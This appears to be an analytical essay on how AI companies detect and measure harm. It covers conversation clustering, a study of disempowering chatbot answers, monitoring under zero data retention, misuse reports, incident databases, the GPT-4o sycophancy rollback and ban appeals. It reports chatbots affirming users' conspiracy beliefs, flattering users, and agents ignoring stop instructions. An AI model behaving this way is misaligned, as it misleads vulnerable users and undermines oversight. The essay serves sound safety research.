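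Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 conversations about home chemistry. Claude gives high scores to 100 of them, and the classifier flags 100 different ones. The cluster's average score and flag rate might look consistent, even though the two models never identified the same conversation as harmful. Someone would have to compare their results conversation by conversation to find the disagreement.

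### When both models miss the same thing

Agreement between a classifier and the model that checks it can be more misleading than disagreement. Suppose each misses 20 of every 100 harmful conversations. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will catch about 16 of the classifier's 20 misses. If both apply the same faulty concept of harm, they may miss the same 20. The comparison would then find no misses, and the company might take that as a sign that the classifier was working well.

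The instructions for the concern score show how this could happen. They included an example for each level, including a friendly chat about books for 1, a heated but civil political debate for 2, possible self-harm for 4, and explicit threats or illegal activities for 5. None of the examples involves a chatbot telling a frightened man that his colleagues really are spying on him. Claude might have given such a conversation a high score anyway, but a classifier built to find threats and crimes would probably not flag it, and a model given these examples could easily miss it too.

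Human raters and Claude scored the same sample of 200 conversations, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. That is strong agreement, but Anthropic's existing tools had already flagged half of the sample. If those tools could not detect some harm that occurs once in every 1,000 conversations, the 100 random conversations in the other half would most likely contain no example of it. Mixing many alarming conversations with mostly ordinary ones also makes it easier for two raters to rank them similarly. Raters who apply the same concept of harm as the model will also miss the same harms.

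Clio can group conversations by topic without using any concept of harm, so a person who reads the groups' titles may notice a danger that nobody had thought to define. Anthropic used Clio to look for such dangers in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited. The election runs were therefore better evidence that Clio could find breaches of existing rules than that it could reveal unfamiliar harms.

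The question Claude answers about each conversation also affects what a reader can notice. If the question is what the user asked for, the conversation with the man who fears his colleagues may end up in a cluster about problems at work, alongside conversations about how to ask for a raise. The harm in his case is in the chatbot's answer, which the summary leaves out.

Clio can miss rare harms. The version that researchers use removes small clusters, which protects someone with an unusual illness but would also hide an unusual crime. The safety version keeps small clusters, but it might still group one conversation about a nerve agent with 200 ordinary chemistry questions, under a title that doesn't mention it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Their published figures exclude business customers, so the figures can't show how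 often the classifiers wrongly flag, for example, a security company's work.

### A harm without a malicious user

Anthropic's researchers have since used similar methods to study how people turn to Claude for emotional support and which values Claude expresses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for *situational disempowerment*, a harm that can occur without anyone having bad intentions. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one of the paper's examples, a person cares about a forest but has no time, so they ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their own values.

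A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values. The researchers therefore mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this potential to the power a doctor has over what patients believe and do, which the doctor may use entirely for the patients' good.

The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

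Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

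In the worst conversations, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" when users described conspiracies against them, or accepted their claims to be prophets. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, over the course of 50 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written.

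| Kind of distortion | Share of conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actions | 0.018% |
| Value judgements | None found |

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, these rates come to about 720 for beliefs and 270 for actions. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because they looked at each conversation separately. If someone sends a message written by Claude, loses a friend and never mentions it again, the record looks the same as if the message had gone well.

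The figures could also overstate Claude's part in harm. A man who thinks his neighbours are watching him may have thought so for years, and might have confronted them whatever Claude said. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviews, studies that follow users over several conversations, and randomised trials, which would provide evidence that a single transcript lacks.

The researchers wrote their definition of harm first and then had a model count the cases that fit, so it didn't come from the data either. The definition is contestable, because a shy person who asks for the exact words of a message may be doing just what they want. The researchers agree that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself. The study does show that many conversations fit their description, including ones in which the user wasn't trying to break a rule.

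### Why approval is a poor sign of safety

User ratings may not be a reliable way to find harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

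Where there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings varied with the type of distortion. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to rate it well. A company that searched for harm only among its badly rated conversations would find many of the cases users regretted but miss most of those in which users adopted false beliefs.

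These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. High approval could also mean that users got the help they wanted and the researchers' definition is too broad. Sharma and colleagues themselves mention that people may have a robust desire to defer. The ratings therefore can't show whether the definition is right.

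Training models to earn high user ratings can do damage, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Companies often train with a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers looked at the one the preference model scored highest. Increasing the number of answers barely changed how likely the top-scoring one was to be disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't reduce them either.

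The model that graded these answers sometimes gave different grades to answers with identical advice because one of them added a phrase like "but you know best". In those cases it was grading polite wording about the user's independence, which may have little to do with whether the user stays independent.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, rising sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been partly responsible, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

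### Finding patterns without seeing the content

Clio analyzes conversations that Anthropic has stored. Many businesses won't let a provider store their conversations, and OpenAI offers some companies that build on its models *zero data retention*, a promise not to keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's automated checks could still examine each request as it came in, but couldn't connect it with earlier ones. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a job into steps that each look like routine research.

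OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to close this gap. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's in a form encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software checks across related requests for signs such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. If it finds something, OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations, for example to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for human review.

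In June, Anthropic had taken the opposite approach to OpenAI's when it began requiring business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. It has since moved closer to OpenAI's. By late November, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), Anthropic was testing a system that lets companies hold their own data, while Private Safety Processing had reached only a small group of firms.

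*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that even when employees can't see requests, the company's software has to read them to scan them. One way to make this safer is to run the scan inside sealed hardware and let customers verify which program is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali discusses such methods as a basis for safety checks. Customers could use them to confirm that nobody had tampered with the program, but not that its definition of misuse was sound. The data retention comparison also notes that neither company had published its criteria for judging activity unsafe.

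Hiding the content also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its network. Over a week, the firm's staff ask a model how to scan for open ports, guess weak passwords and avoid setting off alarms. Together these requests look like an attack, so OpenAI receives the same alert for serious cyber misuse as it would if a criminal gang had sent them. An analyst using Clio could at least read a cluster's title and realise that a supposedly dangerous weapon was a sword in Dungeons & Dragons. OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity, so they can count the alerts but can't tell how many were false.

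The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details, including about how it would handle false positives. What OpenAI learns about its errors will depend heavily on what customers choose to share. The security firm has good reason to show OpenAI its contract with the bank, and an honest company may ask for help with a rogue employee. A gang whose attack never set off an alert has no reason to send OpenAI anything, so staff will learn far more about false alarms than about missed attacks from the conversations they receive.

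## Misuse reports and incident reviews

A company needs investigators to learn about attacks that its safeguards missed. They start from a suspicious account or a reported injury and work backwards. Companies publish some of their findings in reports on banned accounts and in occasional reviews of their own failures, while outside groups keep databases of incidents involving AI. These records describe particular cases in detail that usage statistics lack, but the conclusions they support are limited by how someone chose the cases.

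### What companies report about abuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user was. Then they ban the accounts and help colleagues strengthen defences.

A case therefore becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to write it up. Anthropic said its August 2025 report came from a team that looks for sophisticated misuse and investigates it in depth. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from September, covers only "some of those cases" in which the company disrupted cyber operations over six months. Neither report includes crude scams that nobody noticed, even if they made a lot of money.

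Counts of bans have the same weakness. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Neither number is a rate. Calculating the share of users who abuse a model requires the total number of users, and calculating the share of abusers caught requires the number missed, which nobody knows. If Anthropic banned twice as many accounts the following year, the cause might be more attackers or better detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that such figures partly reflect how much a company invests in detection.

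Investigators also seldom learn how much damage a user did. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggest that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scam workers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

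In another case, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, a difference OpenAI attributes mostly to the accounts' follower counts (over 600,000 and 827). A classifier that read only the tweets could not have predicted this difference. If someone had graded the classifier by views, the same judgement about the same request would have looked like a serious miss for one tweet and a trivial one for the other.

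### A refusal and what came after it

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments about her, accusations of far-right leanings, and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

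At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report followed most of the draft's structure and claimed that the team had launched a set of hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi. One Pixiv account listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, though OpenAI's models don't seem to have made them. The user also said teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers. It isn't clear which model, if any, helped with this plan.

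Hardly anyone saw the campaign's videos and memes. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. This evidence is probably incomplete, because the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The refusal was right because the request described a covert campaign with fake accounts against a foreign politician. That was enough to decide the case in mid-October. The campaign failed, but the refusal would have been just as right if the memes had reached ten million people.

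The small audience also isn't evidence that the refusal did much good, because this group's posts usually failed. The same user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The refusal may have hindered the campaign a little. In November its accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, which ChatGPT might well have suggested at the start.

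This refusal clearly didn't stop the campaign, but it is hard to say that it displaced harm, a common objection to refusals, by sending the user to another tool. There is little sign of harm, and the user may not have needed a tool, having already drafted all six parts of the plan. To measure displacement, OpenAI would also need to know what the campaign would have achieved with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI also can't tell from one case how often displacement happens. It learned about this campaign because the user came back, and it wouldn't learn this way about people who gave up after a refusal or switched to another model for good.

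ChatGPT applied OpenAI's definition of harm correctly, so the case gives OpenAI no reason to change that definition. But the case is relevant to how OpenAI responds to misuse. If OpenAI had banned the account as soon as ChatGPT refused, it would never have seen the hashtag, and the campaign would probably have gone ahead anyway.

### Who decides what counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, which lists the Discord bans, takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one adequate public source. The editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which is an informal version of the philosophers' counterfactual comparison.

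An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. The editors can include a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually leave out one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By that rule, ChatGPT's refusal to help with the Takaichi plan would not be a near harm. The database therefore records safeguard failures but very few safeguard successes.

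The database also records few cases of excessive caution. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary inconvenience, so it would not include a toxicologist whose question goes to a weaker model, although it might include someone who loses an account without justification. A company that revised its harm concept using only such a database would find many reasons to widen it and almost none to narrow it.

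Other collections define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions and found that they differ most on harm that hasn't happened yet. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which mostly means harm that has occurred, such as a death. California's SB 53 also requires a report when an advanced model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model did this and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it in California but probably not in Europe. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls "hazards". Legislators and database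 editors have in effect taken different sides in the philosophical dispute about whether a risk is itself a harm.

Most incident databases depend on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors, notes that this favours large, English-speaking companies and misses whatever nobody reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all of which reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none of which includes a child's own account. Harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations would mostly be missing for the same reason.

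### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

A rise in the total could come from any of them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate them for one kind of harm. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where people in the US sought support about it.

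| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

On these estimates, the share of bad answers almost halved from 2024 to 2025, but the number of people who got one still rose. The database entries in the last row rose sixfold, so a bad answer must have been about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024 (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). That rise therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous chatbots became. Also, only six of the 12 entries concern individual people. Three are safety tests, and three are general stories, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

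The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with its measurements of bad answers, and applied both to every chatbot in the country. Services built around invented characters, which are popular with teenagers, may well do worse than OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues calculate a probability of about 59% that use rose while harm per use fell, 10% that both rose, and 32% that the data can't settle it. The table also counts bad answers as harm, and these were judged largely by OpenAI's standard of a desirable reply. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million bad answers were followed by an injury.

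Success rates for deliberate attacks are difficult to calculate because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Percentages calculated within a database can mislead in the same way. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a code editor. In their main group of 336 records, fully autonomous systems had caused real harm in 54% of cases and simple assistants in 8%. Autonomy may be dangerous, but the catalogue can't show that, because the figures for each type of system depend heavily on who reported its problems. Across all 487 records, real harm occurred in only five of the 285 that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 179 of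 the 202 that came from attacks and failures in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share with real harm in the main group rose from 24% to 40%.

### Sorting incidents takes a concept of harm

Incident data might still provide an independent check on expert opinion about which risks matter. Lambros and Wilson (2026) tried this in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead the project behind the Top 10, a list from the security organisation OWASP that companies use to decide which weaknesses in language models to defend against. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Lambros and Wilson gathered 7,714 incidents and obtained usable labels for 6,639. Of these, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC,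 a database of AI harms and controversies.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each read every incident and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or to "out of scope". The researchers treated a label as most reliable when all three models agreed, less reliable when two did, and least reliable when none did. One person, the project's author, then labeled 1,200 incidents from all three levels without seeing the models' answers. These labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the answers, the author still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. A second reviewer might have disagreed with the first, so it isn't certain who was right, but the categories are clearly hard to apply.

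The expert and incident rankings barely agreed. Their *Cohen's kappa* was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In prompt injection, an attacker slips a model instructions that override the ones it should follow. The experts ranked this threat first, but it came twelfth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies already defend against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. The experts ranked the poisoning of a model's stored memory fourth, but it came sixteenth by incidents, probably because the threat is so new. A low count can mean that a risk is small, that defences are working, or that attackers have only just started.

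By contrast, misinformation ranked second by incidents but thirteenth by expert vote. Many of those incidents are deepfakes, which harm people without exploiting any flaw in a language model, and Lambros and Wilson think this may be why the experts ranked the risk low. If so, the two rankings measure different things, and collecting another 6,000 incidents wouldn't reconcile them.

The models' consensus labeled 2,394 incidents "out of scope", over a third of the total. These include cases where facial recognition systems misidentified people and hiring tools discriminated. The label is correct because the list is about weaknesses in language models, though the people affected would hardly describe their cases that way. Leaving the category out causes a different problem, because almost any set of incidents will then seem to fit the list. The base classifier that Lambros and Wilson used for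 their ranking never chose "out of scope", so it assigned a risk to every incident, including the roughly 38% of reviewed incidents that belonged under none.

Before an incident appears in a chart, a database editor has judged it harmful enough to record, a researcher has picked the search terms used to find it, and a model has assigned it a category. Comparing a company's harm concept with such data therefore mostly means comparing it with the judgments behind those steps. The comparison can still be useful, because if many cases fit no existing category, they are a good place to look for a missing one.

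### How a flattering model exposed a gap

A company that reviews its own failure has evidence that no outsider can get, such as test results and the reasons for a decision. It also decides whether to hold a review and how much to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers to account when the records stay inside the company. OpenAI once published two reviews of the same failure within days, and the second was far more informative.

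On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

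OpenAI's first review, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, criticised the first review as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system outage.

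Before the launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have supported their concerns. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and decided to rely on the users.

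The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't treat it as a safety problem when deciding whether to launch. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and a person who wants reassurance about a bad decision isn't malicious. In practice, sycophancy counted as a personality flaw, and such flaws did not block launches.

OpenAI changed that rule. It said it might stop a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials had gone well. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Later that year it retrained its models for sensitive conversations.

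Neither review includes a count of the people the update hurt. OpenAI didn't need one to identify a kind of harm its tests didn't cover, because a few clear examples are enough, provided people recognise them as harmful. A count would matter next, in deciding how much weight to give the new category relative to others.

The lesson about the testers is less certain. OpenAI wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them, but it didn't say how often testers feel that something is slightly off before a launch that turns out fine. If they nearly always feel this way, their doubts about this update were weak evidence. People easily overrate a warning once they know the outcome, as in the arguments over what OpenAI should have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

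### What aviation and medicine can teach

Supporters of incident reporting usually point to aviation. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes this partly to the industry's habit of examining its own failures. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also voluntarily report less serious events.

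Those reports work because people can admit mistakes safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the scheme, but NASA runs it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that the FAA wanted the scheme run by an independent body with no power to punish anyone. Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA removes identifying details and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which go to other authorities. The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report.

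Even this scheme doesn't produce rates. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports can't show how often something happens. Aviation can measure its progress because someone separately counts flights and miles flown.

The AI field could copy much of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says AI incident databases lack such investigators. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, approved its launch, investigated the failure and wrote the account of it. An outside investigator could have asked how often testers raise doubts before launches that go well.

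Air crash investigations and drug trials are weaker models for AI where people dispute what counts as harm. Nobody disputes that an airliner has crashed, so investigators can go straight to the cause. Drug trials have a similar advantage, since researchers choose an outcome such as survival in advance and compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) accepts both fields as useful models but points out that people disagree much more about what to measure in AI. AI also changes faster. A drug stays the same from one year to the next, so side effects reported by thousands of patients add up to evidence about a single product. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so complaints from January might describe behaviour the model no longer had by May.

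## Appeals against blocks and bans

Incident databases hold few cases in which a company was too cautious. Appeals are a better source of these cases because they come from people the company blocked or banned.

### From notice to reversal

A ban at Anthropic can start with its classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as prompted or fine-tuned Claude models that run alongside the conversation, each designed to detect a specific type of violation. If Anthropic concludes that a user has broken its rules, it may revoke the user's access and send a notice.

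According to Anthropic's help page on appeals, a banned user appeals by logging in to the disabled account and filling in a form. The Safeguards team then looks into why the company disabled the account, and if the team restores it, the appeal counts as an *overturn*. Users can contest a warning by email, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. The page gives no procedure for contesting a single blocked message. A toxicologist whose question goes to a weaker model can complain, but has no formal decision to appeal.

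Belo, a Latin American money-transfer app, went through this process in April 2026, when Anthropic suspended more than 60 of its accounts at once. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them. The notice didn't specify the signals or the violations. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and Anthropic apologized and restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his post went viral, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive.

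If staff did review the signals, the human check failed along with the classifiers. Outsiders can't tell whether the judgement, the threshold or the rule was wrong, because Anthropic would have restored the accounts in any of these cases.

Appeals reveal much less about false negatives. A man who has used a chatbot to find his former partner has what he wanted and won't appeal. She isn't part of the conversation, isn't notified of it, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

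Social media companies can learn more about their false negatives, because other people can see a harmful post and report it. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms such as Facebook and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. It hears from people whose posts were removed and from people who reported posts that were left up. In the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre reviewed more than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform in 63% of cases. It also reviewed nearly 600 removals and disagreed in 52%. Other people can't see a private conversation with a chatbot, so an AI company that offered the same right of appeal would probably hear from few of the people its false negatives had hurt.

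### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes its totals for each half-year. The table uses its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
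| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold in early 2026, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before. But the number of successful appeals grew about 25-fold. If Anthropic had kept granting 3.3% of appeals, it would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000.

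Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate as their number grew. The cautious classifiers launched with Fable 5 probably explain little of this, since they were introduced only on 9 June and a block doesn't by itself count as a violation. A single faulty update could also account for most of Anthropic's 29,000 extra overturned bans, if it was a larger mistake than Discord's bug, which banned about 8,200 people. Or the bans may have been as accurate as before, and the reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient.

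The proportion of bans made for each reason may also have changed. Anthropic bans people for misuse, for creating an account in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and for breaking its terms of service in other ways. It doesn't publish how many bans it makes for each reason, and many may have nothing to do with harm.

In April 2026, Anthropic banned Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent platform OpenClaw, and reinstated him within hours. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that the ban notice cited the usage policy. Steinberger thought he was banned for his work on making OpenClaw run with Claude. Anthropic had just restricted that use because such platforms strained its infrastructure. In October, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026), users complained that they had lost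 their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. If Anthropic banned them under its region policy, the bans and any appeals against them would reveal nothing about its concept of harm.

A change in the mix of appeals could account for the whole rise in the overturn rate. Suppose reviewers overturn 3% of appeals against misuse bans and 30% of appeals against region bans, because users can prove where they live with a document. If region cases grew from 1% of appeals to 28%, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6%, even though reviewers were no more likely to overturn either kind of ban. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks that the company has begun introducing. These checks could have changed the mix in this way.

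The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Anthropic's two 2025 updates mention only the usage policy as a ground for bans, and the January 2026 update adds the region policy and terms of service. But in the half-year that update covers, Anthropic still overturned only 3.3% of appeals. For the explanation to hold, region and terms-of-service cases would need to have become much more common after that period.

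It is also unclear whether all 42,000 overturns came from the 398,000 appeals. Anthropic's help page warns of slow replies after a recent launch. If many June appeals were still undecided at the end of the month, more than 10.6% of *decided* appeals ended in an overturn.

Monthly figures for each ground would rule out some of these explanations. A faulty update would probably cause a sudden rise in overturns, while a change in the mix would show up as more appeals of one kind. To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient, Anthropic could ask its current reviewers to judge a random sample of appeals it rejected in 2025, without telling them the original decisions.

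Comparisons with other companies are not much help. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them directly. Anthropic's 10.6% is much lower, but a low rate can mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers seldom change their minds.

### How many bans were wrong

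The share of appeals that succeed is not the share of bans that were wrong, because about 96.5% of the bans in early 2026 drew no appeal. To see how much the published totals reveal, assume that each appeal belongs to a ban from the same half-year, that every overturned ban was wrong, and that every ban that survived an appeal was right. That leaves 11,002,000 bans about which nothing is known. If all of them were right, the share of wrongful bans is as low as it can be, and if all of them were wrong, it is as high as it can be:

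lowest share = 42,000 / 11,400,000 ≈ 0.37%

highest share = (42,000 + 11,002,000) / 11,400,000 ≈ 97%

Hardly anyone would believe the higher figure, which assumes that Anthropic was wrong to ban everyone who didn't appeal. But the totals are equally consistent with an error rate of 1%, 5% or 20% among those bans. Even at 1%, about 110,000 people would have been wrongly banned and not appealed, more than twice as many as won their appeals.

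The 10.6% applies to everyone who was banned only if people who appeal are like people who don't. In that case, there were about 1.2 million wrongful bans. A spammer with 500 automated accounts may abandon them all without appealing, which would make the true share lower. But an honest user may find it easier to switch to ChatGPT than to wait for a reply, and a guilty one who needs the account for work has a strong reason to appeal. Both would make the true share higher.

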